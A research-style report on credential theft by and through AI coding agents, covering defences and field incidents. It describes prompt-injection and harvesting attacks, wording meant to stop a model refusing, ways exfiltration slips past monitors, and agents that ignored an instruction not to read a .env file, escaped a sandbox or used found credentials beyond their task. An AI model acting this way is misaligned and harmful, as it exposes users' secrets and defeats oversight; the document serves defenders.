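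3. It removes any others that match the user's list of exclusions.
4. If the user has supplied a list of permitted names, it drops everything else.
5. It adds any values that the user has set explicitly.

OpenAI's *Configuration Reference* gives no default for the filter in step 2, so a careful user should set it explicitly, as the example in OpenAI's *Advanced Configuration* does.

Removing environment variables whose names suggest a secret catches `OPENAI_API_KEY` but misses `DATABASE_URL`, which often contains a password. A list of permitted names is safer because nobody has to guess what a secret might be called. Bernstein, a tool that launches coding agents, uses such a list to drop the database address and the keys for Amazon and the payment company Stripe. But it still gives Claude Code an Anthropic key, which the agent needs to reach its model, so a hijacked agent might find one working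 key.

Cleaning the environment also leaves any `.env` file on the disk, and telling the agent not to open it doesn't reliably protect it. In eve.gd's *claude code can consume transmit and compromise your env files* (2026), a developer's instruction file told Claude not to read the `.env` file, and Claude read it anyway. One incident doesn't show how often this happens, but it does show that a model can disregard a written instruction. A sandbox rule can block access to the file even when the model tries to read it.

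### Programs that print their own keys

A host can give a secret to a program and withhold it from the model, but the secret still reaches the model if the program prints it. *How Your Credentials Are Leaked by LLM Agent Skills* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) found that this is common. A skill is a package of plain-language instructions, often with scripts, that teaches an agent a task. Many agents run these scripts on the user's machine with the user's access.

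Chen and colleagues randomly sampled 10% of the 170,226 skills listed on SkillsMP, a public marketplace, as of 12 February 2026. They searched the 17,022 sampled skills for signs of careless or harmful credential handling, which left 3,156 candidates. They then ran each candidate with Claude Code in an isolated container that held fake credentials, each marked so that they could trace a leak to one skill.

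Each skill ran three times on a normal request and three times on material containing planted instructions. A skill went to manual review if it showed signs of a leak in at least two normal runs or at least one run with planted instructions. Three reviewers examined these 1,427 skills and judged 907 harmless, 437 careless and 83 malicious, so about 3.1% of the original sample leaked credentials.

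The carelessly written skills contained 1,371 problems, and 1,007 of these (73.5%) came from printing sensitive values, usually in leftover debugging code. Agent programs capture what a script prints and add it to the model's context. One skill for Google Workspace printed the user's access tokens, and Chen and colleagues confirmed that an attacker could then extract them with planted instructions.

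Printing accounts for 73.5% of the careless problems and about 59% of all 1,708 problems, including those in malicious skills. It affected 352 of the 437 careless skills. Chen and colleagues also describe 466 of the 520 leaking skills as exploitable during normal use, but most of these leak through printed output that goes to the model, so an attacker would still need to read or influence the session.

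These results come from one marketplace and don't account for how many people use each skill, but they show that keeping a secret from the model means controlling program output as well as file access. Chen and colleagues recommend that agent programs remove recognisable credentials from output before the model receives it. Dotenvx's *Redact environment variable secrets in Claude Code* describes a tool that replaces known secret values with a marker. This should catch accidental printing, but a malicious script can alter a secret before printing it or send it out without printing anything.

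A sandbox handles malicious scripts better. One skill in the sample offered weather forecasts while its script read the user's credential file and sent it to a webhook. A monitor of tool calls might record only that the agent ran a weather script. A sandbox that blocked access to the credential file would stop the theft, because its limits apply to every process a command starts.

### Letting another program use the key

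A credential broker is a program that holds a credential and uses it on the agent's behalf. The agent sends the broker a request that contains no secret. The broker checks the destination and the requested action, attaches the credential, forwards the request, and returns the service's response. Neither the model nor the scripts it runs receive the credential, so they can't print it.

SSH has long worked this way. A helper program called `ssh-agent` can hold an unlocked private key and sign login requests for other programs without giving them the key. Inventive HQ's *how to manage permissions and sandboxing* describes a similar arrangement in Claude Code, where a separate proxy checks Git operations without exposing the credentials.

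An MCP server can also act as a broker. When an agent requests a list of issues from the code-hosting service GitLab, the server adds the GitLab key to the request. The agent cannot reach the key if the server is remote. But a local server's key is often in a configuration file that the agent can open, in which case the broker protects very little.

Critics point out that a hijacked agent can misuse a broker without seeing the key. For example, it could ask a Git broker for a private repository, and the broker would attach a valid credential to the request. *MCP-DPT* (Rostamzadeh, Narula and colleagues, 2026) lists a related attack called "confused AI", in which misleading instructions make an agent use its tools in ways that break security assumptions.

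Defenders of brokers can accept that a hijacked agent can do some harm through a broker and still claim an advantage. The broker prevents credential harvesting, so the attacker can't sell the key, use it from another machine or keep it after the session ends. They can do only what the broker permits, and the broker can record every request.

The harm an attacker can still do depends on the broker's rules. A broker should send each credential only to the service it belongs to, or an attacker could have it sent to their own server. It should also refuse requests to create new credentials, because the service would return a new secret to the agent. A broker that forwards every request the agent makes lets an attacker do nearly everything the key would allow until the session ends.

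### Tokens that expire

When an agent must hold a credential, the issuer can limit the credential's lifetime and scope. A token might let its holder read one repository for an hour, whereas many API keys let the holder do everything the owner can until someone revokes them. Services usually issue such tokens through OAuth, a standard in which the user logs in through a browser and the service gives the program a token. MCP added support for OAuth in March 2025.

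Some attackers would use a stolen token within minutes, and many tokens last longer than that. Suppose a token lasts L minutes, a theft is equally likely at any point in its life, and the thief waits d minutes before using it. The chance that the token still works is

$$1-\frac{d}{L}\qquad (d<L)$$

and zero after that. With a one-hour token, a thief who waits five minutes succeeds about 92% of the time, while one who tries the next day always fails. A short lifetime therefore does little against an automated attack, but it spoils stolen tokens for resale and makes old logs less dangerous. Against a fast thief, the narrow scope matters more, because it limits what those minutes are worth.

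Expiry can also fail to protect an access token if a program leaks the refresh token used to obtain new ones. The Google Workspace skill printed both, so a thief may keep access after the first access token expires. Codex can fetch new tokens for its model provider through a helper program, every five minutes by default, but the issuer decides how long the previous token keeps working.

Long-lived keys remain a risk even after their owners notice a leak. Chen and colleagues found that when developers removed credentials from their skills' code, the credentials remained in more than 50 independent copies. A short-lived token in those copies would have expired, but a permanent key works until someone revokes it.

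### How MCP servers store keys

In April 2025, Trail of Bits found that many MCP tools kept long-term keys in plain text. Its examples included official servers for GitLab, Google Maps and the Postgres database. A community-built server for the design tool Figma let users supply their token through a tool call, then saved it in a file that other accounts on the machine could read. On some machines, other accounts could also change the file, so an attacker could replace the token with their own and the victim would unknowingly save their designs in the attacker's account.

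Trail of Bits recommended using OAuth wherever a service supports it, and storing any keys a server has to keep in encrypted operating system storage, such as the macOS keychain. At least one major client, Codex, now offers both. It can log in to MCP servers with OAuth and can be set to store the resulting tokens in the operating system's keyring, though it can also store them in a file.

Progress elsewhere is less clear. Encrypted storage for OAuth tokens doesn't help with services that issue only permanent keys, which users may still paste into configuration files. Chen and colleagues' sample from early 2026 suggests that insecure habits persist, at least among people who write skills. They found 107 skills with credentials written directly into them and 77 that passed credentials through insecure channels such as command-line arguments.

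A keychain also gives only limited protection against a hijacked agent. It protects secrets from other users of the machine and from programs that only read files, but it may still release a secret to a program running under the owner's account, depending on the operating system and its settings.

### The four calls under each measure

None of these measures prevents the first call, which lists the tools. The table shows the likely result of the other three calls if the measure covers whichever program carries out the call. The results for the broker also assume that the user has moved every key to it, including the SSH key.

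| Measure | Call 2: environment | Call 3: SSH configuration | Call 4: webhook |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sandbox denying `.ssh` and unapproved addresses | Returns the secrets | Fails | Fails |
| Environment without secrets | Returns nothing useful | Succeeds | Sends only the list of machines |
| Broker | Returns no real keys | Succeeds | Sends only the list of machines |
| Short-lived tokens | Returns tokens that soon expire | Succeeds | Sends the tokens |

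The sandbox, like ChainWatch's block on the webhook call, acts too late to stop an attacker who reads the agent's replies. Removing secrets from the environment fixes this. With both measures in place, the attacker gets only a list of tools.

The default settings do less than this. If the agent makes the calls as shell commands in Codex, the result of call 2 depends on the name filter, call 3 should succeed, and call 4 should fail unless the user approves network access. In Claude Code with the sandbox off, the operating system doesn't block any of the calls, so protection depends on the permission prompts and on whether the model refuses.

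The defaults are even weaker in ChainWatch's scenario, where the calls go through MCP servers, because the command sandboxes in both products would have no effect on those calls. Someone would have to sandbox the servers too, and start them with only the credentials they need.

### Who can apply each measure

Rostamzadeh and colleagues sorted 49 attacks on MCP systems by which part of the system can stop them earliest. They assigned credential theft and token theft to the host. They then judged how many of the attacks assigned to the host each of 13 existing defences could address. The best, a gateway from Lasso Security, covered 38%.

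That figure is based on what each defence is designed to do, not how it performed in tests. The 13 defences also exclude the sandboxes built into Claude Code and Codex, so the figure doesn't measure how well hosts now protect credentials. But it supports the researchers' complaint that defenders tend to protect tools, which are easy to inspect, and neglect the host, which can do more to prevent theft.

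Their scheme has layers for the host and the server but none for the operator, the person or company that installs and configures the agent. Adding one makes it clearer who has to act:

| Measure | Host's maker | Server's developer | Operator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sandbox | Builds it and chooses the defaults | Makes the server work inside one | Turns it on, denies key files and encloses the servers |
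| Clean environment | Filters variables before running commands | Asks only for the variables the server needs | Starts the agent without unneeded secrets |
| Broker | Sends requests through it | Keeps the service's key on a remote server | Runs it and sets its rules |
| Short-lived tokens | Supports OAuth and encrypted storage | Requests narrow permissions | Chooses the scope and replaces permanent keys |

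Operators have the most to do because the default settings let agents read so much. In a company, they can also stop employees from weakening the limits. The University of Vermont tells its staff that users can't override an administrator's denial in Claude Code's permission rules, but can expand what sandboxed commands may read. Anthropic's documentation describes an administrator setting that prevents this by ignoring users' own read permissions.

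Short-lived tokens also depend on the service that issues the credential. Trail of Bits noted that not every service supports OAuth. If a service offers only permanent keys with full access, the operator can put the key behind a broker but can't make it expire.

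## Do attackers in the field go straight for the secrets?

Many attackers in the field have quickly gone after permanent keys with broad access. In the best-known incidents of 2025 and 2026, nobody has reported an attacker making harmless calls first to earn trust. But few of these incidents resemble the four-call theft, in which the attacker takes over an agent on the victim's side. More often, attackers have used their own agents or ordinary scripts to attack the servers that agents depend on. This affects where defenders should put their monitors, because a proxy between a company's agent and its tools records nothing when the attacker's agent runs somewhere else.

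### Agents on the victim's side

The simplest theft happened to METR, a research organisation that measures what AI systems can do. According to Biometric Update's *Google warns AI agents are automating credential theft at unprecedented scale*, an attacker found an agent's dashboard exposed to the internet and prompted the agent to reveal the API key for its model provider. The attacker used the key for about three weeks, consuming model credits that METR estimated would have been worth about $600,000.

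This attacker needed even fewer than the four calls. They could type requests to the agent, so they didn't have to plant instructions. They could also read its replies, so they didn't need an outgoing call to collect the key. Biometric Update doesn't mention them listing the agent's tools or asking harmless questions first, though a short news account could easily omit these steps. A broker would have stopped this theft, because the agent would have had no key to reveal.

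In August 2025, attackers published altered versions of Nx, a popular tool for building software, in what became known as the "s1ngularity" attack. Many developers installed them. On each machine, a script collected credentials and prompted any AI coding assistants it found to search for more files that might hold secrets. The script uploaded what it stole to public GitHub repositories, so researchers could study the results.

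The assistants' search often failed, but the attack didn't depend on it because the script was already running under the developer's account and could read environment variables and well-known credential files itself. The script also didn't need harmless calls, since it gave each assistant the whole task in one prompt. An MCP proxy would probably have missed everything, because the script read files directly and coding assistants search files with their built-in tools.

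Sekoia, a security company, watched an attacker misuse an agent on a decoy server. The server ran Flowise, a program that connects language models to a company's databases, credentials and tools. The attacker stole the decoy's credentials and also tried to use its agent to help plan attacks.

Prompt injection gets a lot of attention from researchers but is less prominent in these field reports. Microsoft describes instructions hidden in a comment inside an issue on a code repository. People reading the issue in a browser can't see the comment, but an agent reading the raw text can. Microsoft says such content could influence how the agent uses its tools. This is a credible way to reach an agent's secrets, but the example doesn't show that anyone has lost secrets this way.

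### Attackers who bring their own agents

Anthropic reported an early case in August 2025. A criminal had used Claude Code to automate reconnaissance, credential harvesting and network break-ins for an extortion scheme that may have affected at least 17 organisations in a month.

A year later, attackers had a free tool built for this kind of work. ARTEX is an open-source framework for penetration testing, in which a company authorises an attack on its own systems to find weaknesses. The GitHub user Autumn-27 published it in July 2026. Help Net Security's *ARTEX goes from pentesting tool to attacker staple in three months* (2026) reports that attackers were using it within weeks. Autumn-27 made the project closed-source in October, but by then other GitHub users had made more than 12,000 copies.

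Cybersecurity360's *Artex* describes how the framework divides the work among several agents. One agent breaks the operator's goal into targets it can check. A planner then consults a map of what the agents have found and hands out short tasks. Worker agents carry them out with a command line and standard security tools, then add their findings to the map. Each addition makes the planner decide again what to do next.

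The order of steps in an ARTEX attack therefore depends on what the agents discover. They carry out reconnaissance on the victim's systems, but they don't need to find out which tools they have, because the operator installed them. The attacker has no reason to send the victim a `tools/list` message, so defenders can't rely on one as a warning sign. Once the agents are inside a machine, they may go for the same secrets as in the four-call theft. @IT's *偵察から特権奪取まで「わずか数分」 ARTEXのアーキテクチャを“完全解剖* lists reading `.env` files and private keys among the behaviour that Microsoft has observed.

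The fastest of the thefts took five minutes. An agent searched public code on GitHub and found a secret that an application used to identify itself. The agent signed in to Microsoft's cloud as that application and began taking data from Azure Key Vault, a store for passwords and keys. Help Net Security's *AI agents now hunt leaked GitHub secrets* reports that some of the agent's requests failed because they used the wrong version of the Key Vault interface. About 28 seconds later, it succeeded with the right version, without human help.

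Infobae's *Una IA pasó de buscar claves expuestas a robar datos* (2026) points out that five minutes was the time in one observed case, not an average. Press accounts disagree about the software. Help Net Security ties the intrusion to ARTEX, while Cybersecurity360 says Microsoft attributed it only to agentic software in general. Either way, Microsoft observed the theft itself, and the agent went from searching to stealing with no unrelated activity reported in between.

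The victim in this case had no agent to monitor. Its best chance was to revoke the leaked secret before anyone found it. Once someone had found it, only the cloud provider's records could reveal the theft, and a sign-in with a valid application secret looks much like the application's normal activity.

Storm-0940, a group that Microsoft describes as aligned with the Chinese state, used ARTEX in a larger campaign in October 2026. Tom's Hardware's *China-aligned hackers deploy AI agents in massive ConnectWise supply chain attack* reports that the group's automated password guessing produced more than 151,000 failed logins and no successes. The group had also stolen cloud applications' credentials from ConnectWise, a software supplier, and these worked much better. It tried them on the Microsoft 365 systems of more than 2,250 organisations. The security company Huntress counted almost 1,000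 organisations with sign-in activity from the attackers' address and more than 300 where a sign-in succeeded.

Nobody has explained publicly how the group obtained the ConnectWise credentials. The campaign is therefore strong evidence of what attackers do with stolen credentials, but little evidence of the order in which they harvest them. The sign-ins may have come from a script working from a list rather than from an agent, since they went through the victims in sorted order, a few seconds apart.

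Human operators also remain involved in some campaigns. According to Help Net Security, the security company CrowdStrike found that a group with links to China had used ARTEX against more than 200 organisations in 11 days, with a person steering the agents at important decisions. CrowdStrike confirmed attacker activity after a break-in at only nine of those organisations.

Attackers using AntiFox, a modified version of ARTEX, took longer to reach the secrets. In some attacks described in TechRadar's *AntiFox AI agents hijacked by hackers to carry out theft*, they first broke into web servers, though the security company Arctic Wolf couldn't determine how. They then installed software for running commands and searched application files and settings for database logins. In other attacks, they already had working Amazon credentials and started by looking through the victim's cloud account.

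Breaking into the server first shouldn't count as trust-building, because it gave the attackers access they didn't have before.

The harvesting operation that Google described in September 2026 followed a similar order. The attacker first got into an organisation's cloud systems and ran AI agents from there, so the agents' requests came from legitimate addresses. The attacker had used an AI coding chatbot to build the agents, with written playbooks for different parts of the job. The agents looked for vulnerable systems, collected credentials and solved technical problems as they arose. Biometric Update reports that the operation took less than six hours to plan, build and run, and that, according to Google, it compromised thousands of third-party credentials.

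Google separately found more than 23,800 secrets on an exposed server that an attacker used to manage stolen credentials. The system could check whether the secrets worked, so some probably did. But the figure counts stored secrets, and one victim may have lost many.

An ARTEX installation isn't proof of a crime. The security company Censys found 1,465 machines with exposed ARTEX control pages, and only about a tenth of them also ran another tool common in attacks, according to TechRadar. One break-in was an accident. A researcher was running benchmark tests with ARTEX when the agent escaped its isolated environment and entered an internal sales application at WorkOS, which sells tools to developers. The agent took customer data, which the researcher later deleted.

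### Agents that gave away their own instructions

Amazon and Symantec set up decoys that imitated exposed AI services, and attackers in two campaigns used them to run their agents. An agent's program normally has to send the model its instructions and the relevant history with each request, and the owner of the model service can read all of this. The companies therefore got unusually detailed information about both campaigns.

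Moses writes on Amazon's security blog that the company's decoys captured requests from ARTEX agents between 3 October and 5 November 2026, and that these requests included the agents' working memory. Those are the dates of Amazon's observations, so the campaign may have started earlier or continued afterwards. Cybernews' *AI agents stole API keys to bankroll a month of autonomous cybercrime* instead gives them as the dates when the campaign started and was disrupted.

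According to their notes, the agents repeatedly found AI applications exposed to the internet, extracted their API keys, tested the keys, and added them to a shared pool. The model that ran the agents was then billed to the stolen keys, and the agents went looking for more. Such a pool is especially useful with ARTEX because, as @IT explains, ARTEX can switch to another provider or key when one reaches its limit.

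The operators told the agents to work through countries in a fixed order and to put companies' live sites ahead of personal projects. The agents also had to grade each credential by whether it worked and what it could reach.

That routine should make honeytokens more effective against these attackers, because an agent that tests every key it takes would set off the alarm soon after the theft.

The agents' notes are less reliable as a list of victims. They list hundreds of targets, but Amazon cautions that the attackers didn't necessarily breach them all. An agent can also misjudge its own success, so its claims need checking against the target's records. Amazon linked the campaigns to China with only moderate confidence, based on evidence such as the language of the prompts and the time-zone settings.

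Symantec's honeypot caught an agent that the company named Skynet, after a mode in the agent's instructions. TechRadar's *Rogue AI agent engages 'Skynet mode' to search the internet* reports that this mode let the agent take up to 100,000 steps without human approval. The operators mainly wanted to install cryptocurrency-mining software on other people's machines, but they also stole credentials. Their instructions included more than 70 offensive tools, so the agent didn't need to find out what it could do.

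The instructions also presented reading keys and environment variables as normal development work, to keep the model from refusing. This is the closest any of these cases comes to trust-building, but it was done through text addressed to the model and required no harmless calls. A monitor looking for a run of harmless calls at the start of the session would have found none.

Symantec recorded more than 127,000 requests to its honeypot. Most were reconnaissance, attempts to use stolen keys, or searches for exposed configuration files. The requests came from tens of thousands of addresses, but Symantec doesn't say how many attackers sent them or how many victims Skynet had.

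Attackers have a financial reason to go directly for AI keys. Google says the average advertised price of a stolen AI account more than doubled during 2026. Techzine's *First large-scale LLMjacking generates tens of thousands of attacks* describes a marketplace that sold unauthorised access to more than 30 model providers at 40% to 60% below the normal price. A seller who needs a steady supply of keys gains little by spending a long time on any one victim.

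### GitGuardian's test of an unprompted search

GitGuardian, which sells software for finding leaked secrets, tested whether an ARTEX agent would look for credentials without being asked. Help Net Security published the results in an article written from the company's point of view. GitGuardian's researchers planted nine credentials in a simulated GitHub repository, in configuration files, the change history, and side branches, which are parallel versions of the code.

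Some prompts told the agent to look for exposed secrets, while others only asked it to assess the repository's security. The build had no secret scanner, so the agent used ordinary developer commands to read and search the code. In every run where it investigated the repository, it found eight of the nine credentials. It started searching within 6 to 13 seconds, even when the prompt didn't mention credentials.

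One of the recovered credentials was an Amazon key that was deleted from the repository one change after it was added. Git keeps earlier versions of every file, so deleting a key from the current version doesn't remove it from the history.

The speed is striking, but the agent's choice to look for secrets isn't very surprising, because any competent assessment of a repository's security would include a search for leaked keys. Even the general prompts therefore invited one indirectly. A fairer test of whether agents seek out secrets on their own would give them an unrelated task, such as fixing a display error. GitGuardian also doesn't say how many runs there were or how often the agent failed to investigate.

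The model declined to use the credentials it found, so the test measured discovery but not theft. Microsoft's five-minute case partly fills that gap, because the agent there found a secret in public code and then used it.

GitGuardian's other figures help explain why attackers start with a search of public code. It counted 28.65 million new secrets in public GitHub changes during 2025, 34% more than in 2024. When it retested secrets it had confirmed as valid in 2022, more than 64% still worked in January 2026. GitGuardian profits from concern about leaked secrets, but the Microsoft case shows that at least one leaked secret led to a theft.

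### Scripts that attack the servers behind agents

Attackers can steal directly from the software that agents use, without going through an agent. In the InferD study, Hammouchi and Lenzini recorded 601 requests, each carrying a credential-harvesting program, from three addresses. The requests targeted their honeypot's imitation of LiteLLM, a gateway that passes requests to many model providers and often holds the keys for them. On a real installation, anyone with access to LiteLLM's feature for testing whether a tool server works could have used it to start the program.

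The program would have started by reading the environment variables of every program on the machine, looking for about 80 names that usually belong to valuable credentials. It would then have searched configuration files and other places where servers keep secrets, and finally used the machine's own cloud identity to open the company's secret stores. Its author had decided these steps in advance, so it did not need to list an agent's tools or do anything harmless first.

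Its method of getting the secrets out is a bigger problem for defenders. The program would have put the secrets in a fake tool list and returned it in response to the attacker's own request. It would not have needed a separate connection to an outside address, so ChainWatch's rule R3, which is triggered by an outgoing network call after a read, would have missed the theft. Hammouchi and Lenzini conclude that defenders have to inspect the contents of responses. Tool lists are easy to overlook because they normally contain no secrets.

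The attackers were still developing the program. A second version arrived three days after the first and added functions for Microsoft's cloud and Kubernetes, a system that runs programs across many machines. All three addresses sent the same unusual software identifier, which suggests they shared a tool but not necessarily an operator. Because the honeypot never ran the program, these requests are evidence only of attempted theft.

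NadMesh, a botnet (a network of hijacked machines controlled by one operator), stole credentials, if its operator's figures are right. In July 2026, The Hacker News covered a report on it from XLab, a research team at the Chinese security company QiAnXin. The botnet collects cloud keys from environment variables and credential files, including `.env` and Amazon's configuration. Its controller ranks MCP above every other way into a machine, and the botnet gets in through MCP by calling a tool that runs commands.

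MCP attacks made up only 0.78% of the exploit traffic that XLab observed. Attacks on Docker, which runs packaged programs, accounted for 30.31%, and attacks on Jenkins, which automates software builds, accounted for 22.28%. The operator may have found few MCP servers worth attacking. Censys counted 12,520 MCP services on the internet in late April, but only about 90 advertised a tool that runs commands.

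The operator's dashboard reports 3,811 unique Amazon keys. It also shows 17,700 total installations but 95,700 in the previous 24 hours, which can't both be right if they count the same thing. XLab's sensors measured attempted attacks, not successful ones, so XLab can't use them to confirm the number of stolen keys.

An experiment by GreyNoise, a company that monitors internet scanning, suggests that attackers had little interest in MCP servers at first. GreyNoise set up three MCP honeypots: one without a login, one that required an API key, and one that imitated a developer's server with a key deliberately exposed. Scanners found all three within days. After that, GreyNoise saw only the generic probing that any internet server receives, and no attacks designed for MCP. Its account is undated but mentions an event from October 2025, so the experiment probably took place around then.

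Other honeypots have since recorded much more interest. According to Techzine, Pillar Security reported that reconnaissance aimed at MCP servers made up 60% of the attack traffic it saw by the end of January 2026. In September, eSecurity Planet's *Wiz Finds Active LiteLLM and MCP Attacks Targeting AI Infrastructure* (2026) reported that honeypots run by the cloud security company Wiz had captured credential theft, command execution and prompt injection against LiteLLM and MCP servers.

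These findings don't necessarily conflict. Attackers may have become more interested after GreyNoise's experiment. Also, Pillar's 60% covers reconnaissance at decoys that imitate AI services, while XLab's 0.78% covers one botnet's attacks on many kinds of software. A company with an exposed MCP server should expect attackers to probe it, but the company may well have older services that they try more often.

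### The order of events in each case

The table shows what each account establishes about the order of events. "None reported" means nobody has described such a step, which is weaker evidence than a record showing that the step didn't happen.

| Case | Agent's tools listed first? | Harmless calls first? | Source of the record | Theft confirmed? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| METR's model key | None reported | None reported | The victim | Yes |
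| Nx packages | No, the script looked for installed assistants | No | The script and its public uploads | Yes, though the assistants often failed |
| Sekoia's decoy | None reported | None reported | Honeypot | Only decoy credentials |
| Five-minute vault theft | None reported | None reported | Microsoft's investigation | Yes |
| Google's harvesting case | None reported | None reported | Google's investigation | Yes |
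| ARTEX key pool | None reported | None reported | The agents' notes, captured by Amazon | Not for every target |
| Skynet | None reported | None reported | The agent's instructions, captured by Symantec | Yes, but with no count of victims |
| InferD's 601 requests | No | No | Honeypot | No, the program never ran |
| NadMesh | None reported | None reported | Sensors and the operator's dashboard | No, only claimed |

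The most consistent finding is the absence of trust-building, but the way these records were collected exaggerates it. Investigators record the actions that did harm and may leave out harmless ones. They can also only describe attacks they notice, and they are less likely to notice an attacker who successfully imitates ordinary work. Honeypots miss some attackers too. NadMesh, for example, stops attacking any target that returns no result after ten attempts.

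The number of reports also makes the evidence look broader than it is. The FBI issued an alert about ARTEX in November, but Cybernews notes that the alert summarises 11 earlier reports and describes no new incidents.

InferD's capture has no missing steps, because the researchers had the whole program and could see that it contained no harmless phase, but it is only one program in two versions. Attackers who collect keys in bulk have little reason to be patient, because they can abandon a difficult target and try the next one. A spy after one particular company's secrets might behave differently, and these cases can't rule that out.

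The first call of the four-call theft has much less support, because no account describes an attacker who began by listing the tools of the victim's agent. Attackers who bring their own agent or script already know what it can do, and METR's attacker could apparently just ask for the key. The last call isn't always necessary either. METR's attacker received the key in a reply, and InferD's attacker would have received the secrets in a tool list. The environment read is the best supported of the four, because Nx, NadMesh and the program sent to InferD all targeted environment variables.

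Current attackers are also noisy. Microsoft found that ARTEX doesn't try to hide by default, and that its bursts of varied requests and rapid retries stand out in logs, according to Help Net Security's *Chinese and North Korean state hackers add ARTEX AI framework* (2026). The UK's National Cyber Security Centre similarly says that agentic attack tools "trade stealth for speed" and interact with almost everything they find. Decoys are therefore well suited to catching them, and Microsoft recommends both decoys and honeytokens against ARTEX. But the UK agency warns that such tools may become harder to detect once developers design them for stealth.

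## Can a monitor tell a harvest from ordinary work?

Attackers' agents and legitimate agents are both noisy, and they open many of the same files. ChainWatch's rule R1 flags reconnaissance directly followed by access to sensitive data. It would fire on a legitimate session where the client lists its tools when it connects and the agent then opens a `.env` file to fix a database connection.

Narayan and colleagues write that their rules target patterns found in documented attacks but not in harmless workflows. They had no harmless sessions to test this claim on, and cases that security companies have recorded make it doubtful, at least for R1.

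The way a client connects doesn't identify it as an outsider, because the scanners that Santander Pelaez logged opened with the same handshake that ordinary clients sent at the time.

### Honest sessions that look like theft

The security company NordLayer found a clear case while observing how a business used AI. TechRadar's *'I leaked secrets': An AI agent confessed to its own data leak* reports that a quality assurance engineer asked a coding assistant to examine proposed software changes. The project's instructions pointed the assistant to a settings file that held a GitLab access token. The file also held production passwords, a token for an internal human resources system and credentials for a business intelligence service. The assistant read the whole file in ten sessions over three weeks, each time sending the contents to an external AI service, presumably the one running the model.

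The assistant then started work on a fresh copy of the project that lacked the file. It fetched every environment variable on the computer instead, which exposed more passwords. Afterwards it wrote that it had leaked secrets and recommended replacing them. No attacker was involved, but the environment read was the same as the second call in the four-call theft.

In another case from NordLayer, a company's MCP connection blocked an assistant from accessing internal documentation. An employee asked whether a new API token would provide access, and it did. An intruder might also create a credential to get around a restriction, but this employee may only have wanted to read the documents.

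Sophos, which sells endpoint security software, found the same overlap across many customers. In a week of data from June 2026, Claude Code, Cursor and Codex set off rules written to catch human intruders. While doing ordinary work, the agents decrypted credentials saved in browsers, listed the contents of Windows' credential store and wrote to the startup folder, according to The Hacker News (2026).

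Sophos' *When AI agents look like attackers* notes that coding agents respond to failures by trying other approaches. NordLayer's assistant did this when the settings file was missing. The agent in Microsoft's five-minute theft did too, retrying its request with a different version of the Key Vault interface. A monitor therefore can't treat persistence after a failure as a sign of an attack.

The Hacker News' *When the Whole Company Adopts AI* (2026) reports that AI-related alerts rose 685% between February and June 2026, and that 94.1% of them were noise. These figures cover all AI-related alerts, so the share of noise among credential alerts could be higher or lower.

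*Dynamic Reasoning in Next-Gen Detection and Response* (2026) points out that false positives in production are rarely random, because they come from legitimate work that resembles an attack. For example, an engineer might respond to an outage by requesting emergency access and running commands on live systems. A monitor with a low average false-positive rate might still flag nearly every session of the few people who do such work. The paper's test data label each kind of look-alike separately, so researchers can trace every false alarm to its cause.

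An agent can also start using other people's credentials during assigned work without a criminal directing it. According to SC Media, an agent trying to pass a security test in July 2026 broke into Hugging Face's systems and used credentials it found there to get further in.

### What Zavrak's detectors learned from

Harmless and harmful sessions share many actions. Zavrak tested whether a detector can better tell them apart by looking at the pattern of calls or at what the calls contain. The main dataset, RAS-Eval, has 605 harmless and 3,797 attacked sessions, based on 80 tasks involving calendars, alarms, files, databases and web searches.

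Some detectors received only metadata: the name of each tool, a number computed from the arguments, and the length of the response. For others, a small language model turned the text of each call's arguments and response into embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent meaning. Several detectors also received links between consecutive calls and between calls that passed data to each other.

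| Information used | Type of detector | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Metadata and links | Graph neural network | 0.640 |
| Contents and links | Graph neural networks, three designs | 0.891 to 0.917 |
| Contents only | Ordinary neural network | 0.896 |
| Contents only | Decision trees (XGBoost) | 0.975 |

Detection from metadata alone was only moderately better than guessing. Adding the contents improved it a lot, while adding the links helped very little. The most successful detector ignored the order of the calls. It took the average and maximum of each number across all the calls in a session, then passed the results to XGBoost, which combines many decision trees.

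XGBoost caught 92.7% of the attacks and flagged 7.1% of the harmless sessions. Each test used about a fifth of the tasks, so it probably included around 120 harmless sessions and produced about nine false alarms. With so few, the true false-alarm rate could be quite different.

Zavrak also found that a common way of testing detectors makes them look better than they are. Researchers often divide their sessions at random into a training set and a test set, so the same tasks appear in both. A detector can then do well by learning which tools each task normally uses, without learning much about attacks. The metadata detector scored 0.898 with a random division, but 0.640 when every test task was new to it, a drop of almost 26 percentage points. A detector that used contents fell by only 10 points, from 0.992 to 0.891.

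The lower scores are the relevant ones for a company whose developers give their agents new tasks every day. Buyers of such a monitor should ask whether its makers tested it on tasks that weren't in its training data.

### Does this refute the case for order?

Zavrak's results weaken the case for sequence detection. Using the links between calls raised the AUROC by at most two percentage points, and one of the three graph designs did slightly worse than the ordinary neural network. But the study wasn't a fair test of the four-call theft, mainly because of the attacks it used.

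RAS-Eval's attackers falsify individual calls, for instance by changing a safety check's answer from true to false. The agent may still make the same calls in the same order, in which case an order-based detector would miss the attack. In the four-call theft, each call is genuine and the harm comes from combining them.

The detectors also had no information about which call came first, because Zavrak stored each link in both directions. A graph network could detect only that two calls were neighbours, so reading a key and then contacting a website would look much the same as doing the reverse. ChainWatch depends on that order, so the study can't show how much it would help.

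Another reason to be cautious about the high scores for contents is that all the attacked sessions came from one model, GLM-4-Flash, while the harmless ones came from eight. A detector could have learned partly to recognise how GLM-4-Flash writes. Zavrak found that metadata couldn't identify that model's harmless sessions, but acknowledges that the contents still might.

So the study weakens the case for using the order of actions to detect harvesting, but doesn't refute it. The other evidence isn't encouraging either. Zavrak reports that Del Rosario's detector, which looks for attack patterns over time, wrongly flagged 66.7% of harmless data. That is only one detector, trained mostly on synthetic sessions, but nobody has published a good false-positive rate for a detector that uses order to catch credential theft by a coding agent.

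Checking the contents of calls also has limits. On ATBench, another set of sessions, most with only a few calls, the best detector had an AUROC of 0.784. It caught 61.3% of the attacks and flagged 21.1% of the harmless sessions. In one RAS-Eval test, a graph network caught 86.9% of attacks that changed both arguments and responses, but only 36.8% of those that changed the arguments alone. This is worrying for credential theft, because a different file path may be the only visible sign until the secret comes back in the response.

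All of Zavrak's detectors also judge a session after it has ended, so they couldn't block a theft.

### The same actions with a different recipient

*Retrieval Observability Bounds on Provenance Detection for Agent Memory Poisoning* (2026) shows what a detector loses when it ignores one piece of content, the address that data is sent to. The study tested a detector for attacks that plant false information in an agent's long-term memory so that the agent later sends data to the attacker. The detector considered only the types of operation in a session, such as recalling a stored fact or sending a message.

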